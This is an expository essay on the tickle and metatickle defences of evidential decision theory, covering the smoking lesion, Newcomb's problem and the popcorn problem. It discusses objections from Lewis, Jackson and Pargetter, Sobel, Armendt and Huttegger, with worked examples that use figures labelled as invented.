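# Jackson and Pargetter on where the tickle defence of evidential decision theory fails

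## The smoking case and the tickle defence, to 1982

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are two accounts of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. They agree about most ordinary decisions but can disagree when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause. According to the tickle defence, they agree even in these cases, at least for an agent who knows her own desires, because once she has taken those desires into account, her act is no further sign of anything. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the argument most fully, in a 1981 article and a 1982 book, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter attacked it in 1983.

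### Good news and good results

Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The agent lists the acts open to her and the states the world might be in, and she attaches a number, a desirability D, to each combination of act and state. She then scores an act A by the formula

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A & S)

where the sum runs over the states S, and P(S | A) is the probability she gives to S on the supposition that she does A. She should choose the act with the highest V. As Eells (1985), in *Causal Decision Theory*, put it, the best act is the one whose performance would be the best evidence that she will get the good outcomes and escape the bad ones. V therefore measures how welcome the news would be that she is going to do A.

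CDT changes one term:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × D(A & S)

The probability of the state no longer depends on the act, which makes sense only if the act has no influence on the states. A student who takes "I pass" and "I fail" as her states will conclude that studying is wasted effort, since she would have more fun not studying whether she passes or fails. She mistakenly treats the result as fixed, when studying changes it. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, avoided this mistake by taking as states full hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The agent cannot change which hypothesis is true, so she can weigh them by their unconditional probabilities.

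Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Taking both is the dominant act, because it gets her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, but taking only the opaque box is far better news, because it is evidence that the million is there.

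Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates the case for a predictor who is right nine times in ten. V is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two. According to U, the agent should take both, because the money is either there or not. Philosophers have never settled which answer is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewarded those people before they chose, and that each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking both. In *Causal decision theory*, first printed in 1981, Lewis (1988) dismissed one-boxing as an irrational policy of "managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control.

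Most philosophers who thought the agent should take both boxes concluded that Jeffrey's rule had to be abandoned. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells agreed about the boxes but kept the rule. This was attractive partly because Jeffrey's formula has no causal term, and a decision theory that could do without one would not require philosophers to agree on what causation is.

### The smoking lesion

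Newcomb's problem is far-fetched, and a defender of EDT can accept the counterintuitive conclusion that one should take only one box. Medical Newcomb problems are more awkward for EDT. In these, a bodily condition causes both a kind of behaviour and an illness, but the behaviour does not cause the illness. Eells noted that almost everyone accepts the counterpart of taking both boxes in the more realistic cases.

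The standard example comes from tobacco companies. Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that in the 1950s they responded to the news that smokers get more cancer by suggesting that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. They assumed that anyone who believed this would carry on smoking. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, but philosophers kept the story for its structure. In their version, known as the smoking lesion, an inherited condition tends to make people smoke and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. The agent knows all this but doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and she has to decide whether to smoke. Smoking is the dominant act, since she is better off smoking whether or not she has the lesion. But smoking is also a sign of the lesion, so by EDT she should apparently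 give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news.

Some invented figures show how this happens and how the tickle defence is meant to prevent it. Of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Ninety per cent of people with the lesion crave cigarettes, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Eighty per cent of people with the craving smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those without it, and these rates are the same whether or not people have the lesion. This gives the following numbers of people.

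| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and craving | 144 | 36 |
| Lesion, no craving | 2 | 18 |
| No lesion, craving | 64 | 16 |
| No lesion, no craving | 72 | 648 |
| Total | 282 | 718 |

Cancer develops in 50 per cent of carriers and 1 per cent of non-carriers, whether or not they smoke. The agent values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100.

Take an agent who regards herself as a typical member of this population and knows nothing else about herself. Among the 282 smokers 146 are carriers, so the chance of the lesion given smoking is about 0.52. Among the 718 abstainers 54 are carriers, a chance of about 0.075. Her chance of cancer is then about 0.264 if she smokes and 0.047 if she does not, and the scores are

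V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.264 ≈ −16.4

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.047 ≈ −4.7

So she should abstain according to EDT. CDT uses the overall chance of cancer, 108 in 1,000, for both acts. Smoking then scores −0.8 and abstaining −10.8, so smoking is better by 10, the value of the pleasure.

Now suppose that she notices the craving. She belongs to a smaller group, the 260 people who crave cigarettes, and 180 of those are carriers. Of the 208 cravers who smoke, 144 have the lesion; of the 52 who abstain, 36 do. The proportion is about 0.69 in both groups. Her chance of cancer is about 0.349 whatever she does, and the scores become

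V(smoke) ≈ −24.9

V(abstain) ≈ −34.9

The craving is strong evidence of the lesion, so both scores fall a long way. But the agent already has that evidence, and abstaining doesn't make the lesion any less likely. Smoking also scores higher for an agent who notices that she has no craving. Her chance of having the lesion is about 0.027 whether or not she smokes, and smoking scores about +7.7 against −2.3 for abstaining. In both groups smoking scores 10 more than abstaining, the same margin as under CDT.

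The craving here screens smoking off from the lesion. A fact R screens an act A off from a condition L when, given R, the act does not change the probability of the condition: P(L | A & R) = P(L | R). Smoking and the lesion are correlated in the population as a whole, but not among cravers alone or non-cravers alone. The "tickle" of the tickle defence is the craving, which the agent can notice in herself.

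The example works because it stipulates that cravers smoke at the same rate with or without the lesion. If instead 90 per cent of cravers with the lesion smoke, but only 60 per cent of cravers without it do, a craver's chance of having the lesion is about 0.77 if she smokes and 0.36 if she abstains. V is then about −28.8 for smoking and −18.6 for abstaining, so by EDT the agent should again abstain, whether or not she has the craving. A defender of EDT therefore needs a reason to think that an agent's self-knowledge will account for the whole correlation between smoking and the lesion, and Eells tried to supply one.

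### Eells's argument

Eells first assumes that a common cause can lead a rational person to a symptomatic act (his term for an act that indicates the presence of the cause) only by giving her beliefs and desires on which that act is best. In the smoking case, the lesion makes her want a cigarette, and she deliberates and concludes that she should smoke. Eells also assumes that the agent herself believes this about the lesion. He needs this second assumption because the probabilities in V are the agent's own, so the screening depends on how she thinks the lesion works, whatever the medical truth is.

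A lesion might also leave someone's desires alone but change how she reasons from desires to acts. Under this assumption, Eells's agent discounts that possibility too. In a passage quoted by Khan (2023) in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, she believes that whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, will overwhelm any influence the common cause has at that stage. That is believable enough for a careful reasoner facing a simple choice, but it is an assumption about her, and Jeffrey's formula does not guarantee it.

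In the revised figures above, carriers give in to the craving more often. If they do so because their craving is stronger, the problem is that the desire has been described too crudely. The agent should take the strength of her craving into account, and the remaining correlation may then disappear. If carriers give in more often for some reason that has nothing to do with what they want or believe, the premise is false and the correlation remains.

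The agent must also know what her beliefs and desires are. Armendt (1988), a critic of the defence, states the requirement in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* as full awareness, or full enough awareness, of one's beliefs, desires and deliberation, and doubts that it is an obvious principle of practical rationality. Lewis had already objected in 1981 that decision theory ought to have something to offer people who lack such knowledge. Eells did consider the difficulty, and according to Huttegger, the seventh chapter of his book includes an attempt to distinguish conscious from unconscious beliefs. But a person who is mistaken about what she wants cannot reason from an accurate description of herself, so the basic argument does not apply to her.

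The remaining premise concerns the illness. Eells and Sober's *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986) later described the book as assuming that a common cause forms a conjunctive fork with its joint effects. In a conjunctive fork, a notion from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, the cause makes each of two effects more probable, and the effects are independent of each other both when the cause is present and when it is absent. In the invented population, carriers of the lesion smoke more often than other people (73 per cent against 17) and get cancer more often (50 per cent against 1). But among carriers, smokers are no more likely to get cancer than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without the lesion. The lesion therefore accounts for the entire link between smoking and cancer. Eells and Sober went on to defend EDT without this assumption, but the 1982 argument depends on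 it.

The conclusion follows in a few steps, which Khan sets out in similar form. Write CC for the common cause, as Eells did, A for the symptomatic act and ~A for its omission, and R for the full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Since the cause reaches the act only through R, then once R is given the cause makes no difference to the probability of the act:

P(A | R & CC) = P(A | R & ~CC)

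Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so the act makes no difference to the probability of the cause either:

P(CC | A & R) = P(CC | ~A & R)

Here the fork comes in. If smoking bears on cancer only by way of the lesion, and the agent takes this to hold for people with her beliefs and desires too, then an act that is no sign of the lesion is no sign of cancer:

P(cancer | A & R) = P(cancer | ~A & R)

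Finally, the agent knows R. She gives it probability 1, so it drops out of the formulas and P(cancer | A) equals P(cancer). U differs from V only in using P(S) in place of P(S | A). The two scores are therefore equal for this agent, and she smokes.

Eells's argument depends heavily on the agent's causal beliefs, but these affect her choice only by shaping her conditional probabilities. She then applies Jeffrey's formula unchanged, with no causal term added. Eells could therefore accept all his opponents' verdicts about the medical cases and still deny that those verdicts counted against EDT.

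### From tickles to metatickles

These steps do not require the agent to feel anything. In the simple version of the defence, the screening fact is a sensation or an urge, and whether the agent has one is a matter of luck. Huttegger illustrates the idea with an agent whose left little finger tickles whenever the million is in the box. She can tell from the tickle whether the million is there and ignore what her choice indicates. Most people have no such sensation, and a lesion might well work without producing a craving that its carriers could recognise.

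Eells replaces the urge with R, a proposition about what the agent believes and wants and how strongly. Philosophers came to call this a metatickle. A rational agent always has some beliefs and desires, and she acts on them whether or not they come with a distinctive feeling. If the common cause influences a rational agent's choice at all, it must do so through her beliefs and desires, so R covers every way it can influence her choice. A mild preference for smoking will therefore serve as well as a craving. Eells follows the same order in his seventh chapter where, according to the table of contents, he treats "the tickle defense" first and then moves to a more general setting and weaker assumptions.

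The more general defence requires more self-knowledge. An agent can easily notice a craving, but knowing R means knowing her own degrees of belief and strengths of desire, at least those that bear on the choice, which is much harder.

Because R need not be a bodily urge, the argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, which involves no lesion or craving. A reliable predictor must base his forecast on something, and it is reasonable to suppose that some earlier state of the agent both influenced the forecast and leads to her choice. Eells, who devotes his eighth chapter to the problem, assumes that this state leads to her choice through her beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a shorter version in which the beliefs and desires are themselves the common cause of forecast and choice. In either version, an agent who knows her beliefs and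 desires already has any evidence about the forecast that her choice could provide.

Let p be her probability that the million is in the opaque box. Before she took R into account, p was high on the supposition that she would take one box and low on the supposition that she would take both, which is how one-boxing came to score $900,000. Given R, p is the same on either supposition, and the scores are

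V(one box) = p × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, whatever the probability p that the opaque box is full. An agent who thinks the predictor anticipated this reasoning will set p close to zero and expect to get little more than $1,000. Under EDT she should still take both boxes, because leaving the transparent one would no longer be evidence that the opaque one is full.

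## The objection of 1983, its postscript and Eells's reply

Lewis had answered the tickle defence before Jackson and Pargetter, in the 1981 paper that set out his version of CDT. Brian Skyrms, another early causal decision theorist, argued in 1982 that attempts of this kind to bring the two theories together fail.

Lewis conceded that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, because she could learn nothing new about a hidden cause from her act. But partly rational people also have to make decisions, and he thought a decision theory should cover them. Such a person could face a Newcomb problem because something other than her beliefs and desires influences her choice, or because she cannot tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until she sees herself act. Jeffrey's rule might then lead her to make the wrong choice.

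Lewis also held that a noncausal theory is adequate when the causal relations happen to suit it, as they very often do, but that even then the full story is causal. The smoker who knows about her craving is such a case. On Lewis's view, smoking is reasonable because it does not cause cancer, and the equality of her conditional probabilities is a lucky by-product of her self-knowledge. Eells answered that the main complaint against Jeffrey's rule had been that it gave bad advice, and that if the advice is good, an opponent has to explain what is still wrong with the rule.

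### The paper and its postscript

Jackson and Pargetter took up the dispute in "Where the Tickle Defence Goes Wrong" (1983), a five-page article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, which had printed Lewis's paper two years earlier. Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden reprinted the article with a new postscript in *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* (1985) and placed Eells's "Reply to Jackson and Pargetter" directly after it. Eells lists the reprint under Jackson's name alone and says the postscript is about what he had called the metatickle defence.

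This publication record shows the objection's target and the order of the exchange, but not which premise Jackson and Pargetter denied or how Eells answered them. The variations below are therefore illustrations, not their arguments.

The subject of the postscript matters because the metatickle defence, which needs no felt urge, is harder to attack than a version that needs one. Its two main premises are that the agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows what these are. An opponent has to deny one of them. Either could be false of a particular person, and two changes to the smoking example show what happens when each is false.

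### An agent who cannot detect her craving

Suppose the invented population is the same as before, but the agent cannot tell whether she has the craving. The first calculation then still applies, and according to EDT she should abstain.

Eells's assumptions about the lesion all still hold here, and the craving still screens off smoking from the lesion. But the premise about self-knowledge fails. The agent doesn't know whether she has the craving, so she cannot use the screening off. If she smokes, that is evidence that she has the craving, which is evidence of the lesion.

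She does not have to be certain about the craving for the defence to work. If the other figures stay as they were, the difference between the two scores is

V(smoke) − V(abstain) ≈ 10 − 32.6 × [P(craving | smoke) − P(craving | abstain)]

where 32.6 is the expected loss from the extra cancer risk that goes with the craving. An agent who thinks it 50 per cent likely that she has the craving should abstain by EDT, by a margin of about 13. At 90 per cent she should still abstain, though only by 0.4. At 95 per cent smoking is ahead by about 4, and the margin reaches the full 10 only when she is certain. Smoking also comes out ahead if she is nearly sure that she has no craving, which in this example means a probability of about 5 per cent or less.

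A defender of EDT might object that the case makes no sense, because an agent who calculates V has to know how much she values smoking, and so apparently already knows what she wants. The example avoids this objection by having everyone value smoking at +10, whether or not they have the craving. The craving is then an extra urge on top of what the agent values. But then the lesion influences her through something other than the values in her calculation, which casts doubt on the other main premise of the defence.

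If the craving is instead part of what she values, an agent who cannot detect it may not be able to work out her own scores. EDT still applies to her, because it is a standard for which act is rational given what an agent actually believes and wants, and people can meet or fail that standard without calculating anything. Someone can enjoy smoking, be quite unsure whether her wish to smoke is the ordinary kind or the kind that carriers have, and still need to decide. Her act would be evidence about which kind it is. She is close to Lewis's second type of agent, who learns how strong her desires are by watching what she does.

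### A craving that explains only part of the correlation

The second variation is a more extreme version of the case in which carriers give in to the craving more often than other people. The agent knows that she has the craving. Ninety per cent of cravers with the lesion smoke, compared with 40 per cent of cravers without it, which gives these numbers for the 260 people with the craving.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
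|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 162 | 18 |
| No lesion | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 194 | 66 |

Her chance of having the lesion is about 0.84 if she smokes and 0.27 if she abstains. By EDT, smoking scores about −31.9 and abstaining about −14.4, so she should abstain. By CDT, she should smoke, since the overall chance of the lesion among cravers is still 0.69 and smoking still scores 10 more than abstaining.

Here the agent has all the self-knowledge that the simple tickle defence requires, but the premise that the lesion works only through the craving is false.

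EDT can favour smoking even if the screening is imperfect. The agent gains 10 by smoking and would lose 100 by getting cancer, so EDT favours smoking as long as the act raises her estimate of the cancer risk by less than ten percentage points. If 90 per cent of carriers with the craving smoke, for example, EDT favours smoking when at least 79 per cent of non-carriers with the craving also smoke, but favours abstaining when only 78 per cent do.

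In Newcomb's problem the margin for error is far smaller, because the sure gain is only a thousandth of the possible prize. EDT will favour taking both boxes only if doing so lowers the agent's probability that the million is there by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So EDT could still recommend taking one box to an agent whose self-knowledge is good enough for the smoking case. Armendt's "full enough awareness" therefore requires much more self-knowledge in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking case.

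The defence may be rescued here, as it may with the milder figures, if the agent takes the strength of her craving into account. But this won't rescue it if the lesion weakens people's resolve at the last moment, after they have decided not to smoke. Eells's agent assumes that her rationality will overcome such influences, but the figures for this population are evidence against that assumption. She would need some reason to think that she is less susceptible than other cravers.

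Jeffrey ran into a case of the same form when he tried to repair EDT. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, explains the repair, which depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an act, then compares the score for doing it with the scores for doing something else instead. The act is ratifiable if no alternative scores higher. Under ratificationism, she should choose a ratifiable act.

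Jeffrey's example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners separately decide whether to confess. Each gets −4 if both confess and −1 if neither does. If only one confesses, he gets 0 and the other gets −10. Confessing is the dominant act. But each prisoner expects the other to act as he does, so under the unrevised rule he should stay silent, which scores about −1, while confessing scores about −4. Suppose that once a prisoner knows his own decision, his act gives him no further evidence about what the other will do. If he has decided to confess, he expects the other to confess too, so confessing scores about −4 and silence about −10. If he has decided to stay silent, he expects the other to do the same, so confessing scores about 0 and silence about −1. Confessing scores higher in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable act.

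Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which this fails. Anything that might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess is likely to affect the other in the same way. Each prisoner's act therefore remains a sign of what the other does, even after he knows his own decision. Only silence is then ratifiable, although Jeffrey still thought that the prisoners should confess. By 1983 he no longer regarded ratificationism as a full solution.

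Sobel accepts that the variant is possible but doubts that it is plausible. A change of mind does not count as a stray influence here, because the prisoner is supposing that his decision is final. That leaves something like a brain haemorrhage or a secretly administered drug, and it is hard to see why a prisoner would expect that to happen to both of them or to neither. The smoking case needs no such coincidence, because a single lesion could both raise a person's risk of cancer and weaken her resolve. So the second variation is more believable than van Fraassen's, though the two have the same structure.

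### Eells's position in 1985

Eells's *Causal Decision Theory*, published in the same year as the reply, makes a conditional claim for EDT. As Sobel quotes it, EDT will give correct prescriptions if the decision maker appropriately monitors his deliberation, which includes knowing his beliefs and desires. The claim does not cover agents who fail to monitor themselves, so it does not answer an objection about them. It doesn't weaken Eells's earlier position either, since the 1982 argument already assumed self-knowledge.

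Eells recognised this drawback. Sobel also quotes him as saying that it is desirable for a decision theory to apply to "less sophisticated agents", which is very close to what Lewis had said in 1981. Sobel suggests that this wish may have helped to move Jeffrey from defending EDT to revising it. Eells distinguished three kinds of metatickle defence, granted that each had weaknesses, and thought one stronger than the others.

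Eells did not think that these weaknesses favoured CDT. He used an example to argue that CDT needs a metatickle defence as well. If he was right, both theories sometimes depend on the agent's knowledge of herself. But CDT does not need the defence in the smoking case, because it holds the chance of the lesion fixed and so puts smoking ahead by 10 in both variations. Eells's point must therefore depend on decision problems of another kind, and it leaves EDT at a disadvantage in the medical ones.

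That disadvantage matters because the defence was meant to achieve so much. Armendt names Eells as the most thorough defender of the view that CDT is superfluous, meaning that EDT gives the right answer wherever a theory of rational choice is relevant. To refute that view, an opponent needs only one kind of agent who has a real decision to make and whom EDT advises badly. The agent in the first variation seems to be one, unless a defender holds either that abstaining is right for her or that no theory of rational choice applies to people who are unsure what they want, which would exclude a great many people.

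Eells changed the defence to meet objections about self-knowledge. In work from 1984 on, he described an agent who reconsiders her choice several times, each time taking account of her own inclinations, until her act is no longer evidence of anything it doesn't cause. This revision gives her a way to acquire the self-knowledge he had assumed in his 1982 argument, but it does not show that the earlier argument applied to agents who lacked it.

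### The popcorn problem

Sobel objects to the revised defence even granting that reconsidering does all that Eells hoped. In his example, a cinemagoer badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, and has decided to stay in her seat. She is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, when and only when there is some left. Since she is very suggestible, she expects to change her mind and go only if the signal has influenced her. Going would therefore be an excellent sign that there is popcorn.

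In an example with invented figures, going scores +10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying scores −2 and 0 respectively. Her probability that there is popcorn is 0.01, but it rises to 0.99 on the supposition that she goes. The expected score of going is then −9.8 under CDT and +9.8 under EDT, while that of staying is about 0 under both, so CDT recommends staying and EDT recommends going. She ought to stay, because she is almost certain that there is no popcorn to buy.

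Unlike smoking or taking both boxes, staying is not a dominant act here. This matters to Sobel's argument because a dominant act scores higher whatever probabilities the agent ends up with, even if her reasoning has changed them, as long as they no longer depend on her act. In the popcorn problem, such changes do matter. The cinemagoer works out that going scores higher and becomes more confident that she will go, which she takes as evidence that there is popcorn. By the time her act has stopped being evidence, she is nearly certain that the popcorn is there, and going still scores higher. CDT would now favour going too, if she applied it to her new beliefs, but only because her own reasoning has convinced her that there is popcorn.

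Sobel concludes that no version of Eells's defence can work in this case, which seems too strong. The signal presumably affects her by making her want to go more than she did before. If she could examine her desires before doing any calculation, and found no new desire to go to the lobby, she would have good evidence that the screen was not flashing. Deciding to go for some other reason would then not be evidence that there was popcorn, so according to EDT she should stay. The original defence of 1982 can therefore deal with the popcorn problem, but only for an agent with the self-knowledge that Lewis said many people lack.

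## Deliberation in place of introspection, 1984 to 2023

Eells's 1982 argument requires the agent to know her beliefs and desires before she starts to decide. In a 1984 article on the dynamics of deliberation, he described how she could learn about them while deciding. Someone who isn't sure how much she wants a cigarette can work out which act scores higher, notice which way she is leaning, and treat that as information about herself.

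### Eells's feedback loop

As Sobel sets out the procedure, the agent first calculates V for each act from her initial probabilities, and the result inclines her towards one of them. In Newcomb's problem that inclination is evidence, because anything that makes her more likely to take one box also makes it more likely that the million is there. She therefore revises her probabilities for the acts and the states, calculates V again and adjusts her inclination. She repeats this until the values of V, her probabilities and her inclinations stop changing. Eells claimed that by then her act will no longer be evidence about anything she believes it does not influence. V and U are then equal, and EDT agrees with CDT.

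Skyrms had already studied a loop of this kind in 1982 and found that it can stop too early. He assumed that the agent grows more confident that she will do whichever act currently scores higher, a rule Huttegger calls Skyrms's law of motion. He also granted Eells that her act becomes weaker evidence about the million as she makes up her mind, with the gap between P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) shrinking to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

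While she is undecided, the gap is wide, so taking one box scores higher and she leans towards it. Just before she becomes certain, the gap is so small that taking both boxes scores higher, and she starts to lean towards that instead. She settles where the two scores are equal.

Some invented figures show where the scores are equal. Let x be her probability of taking both boxes, and let the gap be 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is evenly divided and zero when she is certain. The sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, so the scores are equal when the gap is 0.001, at x ≈ 0.0003 and x ≈ 0.9997. She will settle on both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97 per cent sure of taking them. Otherwise she ends up at the lower value, "almost sure that one box is the way to go", in Skyrms's phrase.

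The smoker from the earlier example does a little better. If the gap in her cancer risk is 21.7 percentage points when she is evenly divided, and shrinks in the same way, she ends up with a 13 per cent chance of smoking. She settles on smoking only if she starts out at least 87 per cent sure that she will.

Eells replied by giving up the law of motion. His agent also feels some urgency to act, which keeps her from lingering in indecision, and he argued that she will end up taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that EDT is supposed to judge acts by the agent's probabilities and desirabilities alone, not her impatience, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency by itself would lead her to take two boxes rather than one. In the invented figures, the resting point is so close to certainty of taking one box that a hurried agent might well just take it.

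### Slips between choice and act

Eells also had to repair his 1982 argument's assumption of a conjunctive fork, in which the lesion accounts for the whole link between smoking and cancer. Not all common causes fit this pattern. If the lesion varies in severity, for instance, carriers with a worse form might both smoke more and get cancer more often, and smoking would then be a sign of cancer even among carriers.

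In 1986 Eells and Sober defended EDT without the fork, using premises about rational deliberation instead of causation, so they no longer needed to know how the lesion divides its effects. If the agent's reasoning determines her choice, and she knows what has gone into that reasoning, she learns nothing new about cancer from her choice. She might still choose one thing and do another, but Eells and Sober assumed that she regards the direction of any such slip as random with respect to the outcome.

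Armendt lists symmetric slips as a premise of the resulting defence, along with the familiar premises about how the agent chooses and how well she knows herself. His main criticism is of the premise about slips.

He states symmetry as an equation. Write CC for the common cause and R for the agent's beliefs and desires, as before. Then

P(does A & chose ~A & R & CC) = P(does ~A & chose A & R & CC)

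and the same must hold when the common cause is absent. Take 200 carriers with the same beliefs and desires, of whom 100 choose to smoke and 100 choose to abstain. If 10 of the abstainers give in and smoke, then 10 of those who chose to smoke must somehow fail to. The number of smokers is still 100, so if people's choices were no sign of the lesion, their acts aren't either.

Now suppose that only two of the carriers who chose to smoke fail to do so, while ten of the carriers who chose to abstain still give in. Then 108 carriers smoke and 92 abstain. Another 200 people have the same beliefs and desires but not the lesion, and half of them smoke. Across both groups, the chance of having the lesion is about 52 per cent for smokers and 48 per cent for abstainers. Self-knowledge cannot remove this difference, because the difference does not come from anything the agent believes, wants or concludes.

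Eells and Sober answered that an agent who expects to be pushed into one act however she deliberates should not think that standards of rational choice apply to her. Armendt agrees about that extreme case. But asymmetric slips can fall far short of making an act inevitable, and he sees no reason why decision theory should then stop applying. According to Eells and Sober, decision theory applies less as the asymmetry grows, so EDT fails only to the extent that no decision theory applies. Armendt doubts that whether decision theory applies is a matter of degree. He adds that even if it is, EDT still fails in problems where standards of rational choice largely apply.

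The figures support him. Only 12 of the 200 carriers slip, so 94 per cent of them do as they have chosen, and it would be odd to tell them not to bother deliberating. The asymmetry does no harm in the smoking case, since it raises the smoker's estimated cancer risk by only about two percentage points, well short of ten. But in Newcomb's problem, the same pattern of slips would make the million four percentage points more likely if the agent takes one box than if she takes both. That difference is worth $40,000 in expected value, more than the sure $1,000 from the second box, so EDT would recommend taking one box.

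### Whether CDT needs metatickles too

In 1985 Eells used an example to argue that CDT also needs a metatickle defence. Armendt discusses a simplified version, which Eells published with William Harper in 1987. In it, a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose option C, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
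| C | 4 | 2 |

CDT's advice depends on the agent's initial probability that the predictor forecast C. It recommends B if that probability is below one third, C if it is between one third and one half, and A if it is above one half. Yet if she decides on A, she should expect a forecast of "not C", in which case B would be better. If she decides on C, she should expect a forecast of C, and A would be better. Only B still looks best once she has decided on it. Eells and Harper concluded that B is right and that CDT is wrong whenever it recommends something else. Eells wanted to correct CDT with metatickles, while Harper preferred to add a test for choices that still look best once made.

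Armendt denies that anything needs correcting. An agent who thinks a forecast of C is more likely than not should choose A, because A has the best expected payoff given what she believes. If she learns something by watching herself deliberate, she should use it, and CDT applies equally well to her new probabilities. Some agents will then choose differently from others, but only because they have different information.

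This seems right as a defence of the rule, though it leaves open how much an agent should find out before applying it. The example does not favour EDT without metatickles either, because that theory would recommend C, since choosing C makes a payoff of 4 almost certain.

### Acts that are right but not dominant

Sobel used the popcorn problem to argue that reaching Eells's steady state is not enough when the right act, here staying in one's seat, is not dominant. He blamed the history of the subject for the neglect of such cases. Nozick had presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility. Philosophers later recast it as a conflict between two kinds of expected utility, to which the dominance of two-boxing is incidental. Sobel thought that if they had promptly constructed examples without a dominant act, probably nobody would have tried a tickle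 defence.

He also used the popcorn problem against Jeffrey's ratifiability rule, under which an agent should choose an act that scores at least as well as any other on the supposition that she has finally decided on it. If the cinemagoer has decided to go, she is nearly certain that there is popcorn, and anything that stopped her on the way, such as a stroke, would have nothing to do with the vendor's stock. With the payoffs used earlier, going scores about +10 and staying about −2, so going is ratifiable. Suppose instead that she has decided to stay. If she then found herself going after all, the most likely explanation would be that the hidden signal had overridden her decision, which would mean there was popcorn. Going therefore scores about +10 again and staying about 0, so staying is not ratifiable. Under Jeffrey's rule, then, she should go to the lobby.

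The verdict depends on how one defines ratifiability. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines a ratifiable act as one that has the highest U, not the highest V, on the supposition that the agent performs it. On that definition, going and staying are both ratifiable. Given that she goes, there is almost certainly popcorn, so going is better. Given that she stays, there is almost certainly none, so staying is better. The rule therefore no longer excludes the right act, but it doesn't select it either.

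In *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), Eells argued that the example is not a counterexample to EDT or to his account of deliberation. One could press this complaint by asking whether going to the lobby is really a mistake, which may depend on why her act is a sign of popcorn. Sobel mentions that the signal could be replaced by a manager who reliably predicts what she will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. In that version, people who reason their way to the lobby usually find popcorn there, so the evidence she gathers by deliberating is good evidence. Going cannot be defended this way in the original version, where she learns nothing from her calculations about what has been on the screen.

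Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, continued to hold that ideal followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some problems without a dominant act. He added that they would sometimes hope for different things even when neither had a choice to make. An example might be a father who knows nothing of his daughter's cravings. Judged by news value, he should hope to hear that she does not smoke, although smoking would do her no harm. Her knowledge of her own cravings does not change this, because he does not share it. Sobel thought such cases matter if a theory of choice should fit with a theory of what it is rational to want.

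### Huttegger's reconciliation

In his 2023 model, Huttegger returns to Newcomb's problem and to the agent whom Skyrms left almost sure of taking one box. In Skyrms's model, the evidence fades only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. Huttegger keeps the law of motion but lets the evidence fade as she learns about herself, whether or not she has nearly decided.

The model therefore tracks three quantities: her probability of taking both boxes, P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes). The first rises when two-boxing scores higher and falls when one-boxing scores higher. The two conditional probabilities move towards each other, and once they are equal they stay equal. Huttegger calls this convergence the independence dynamics.

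Suppose the conditional probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each round of reflection halves the gap between them. After nine rounds the gap is about 0.0016, and taking one box still scores higher. After ten it is about 0.0008, and taking both boxes scores higher from then on. Until that point the agent may have become steadily more confident that she would take one box. She now becomes more confident that she will take both, and given enough time she becomes certain of it. In the smoking case two rounds are enough, because the gap only has to fall from 21.7 percentage points to below 10.

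She passes through a point where the two acts score the same, which is where Skyrms's agent stops. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there. As long as her act is still evidence about the million, she may have more to learn, and any further weakening of that evidence will lead her to prefer taking both boxes.

Her final confidence that the million is in the box depends on further assumptions. If the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, they meet at 0.5, which Huttegger regards as an artefact of that simplification. If she also takes her growing certainty about two-boxing as a sign that the predictor foresaw it, both can fall to zero. She makes the same choice in either case.

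This argument depends mainly on the independence dynamics, which Huttegger offers as an assumption about what deliberation achieves. He says that deliberation will not always achieve it. An agent may repeat the same thoughts without producing new information. She may also believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could discover by reflecting. That belief is not irrational, and if it keeps the gap wide enough, she may end up taking one box.

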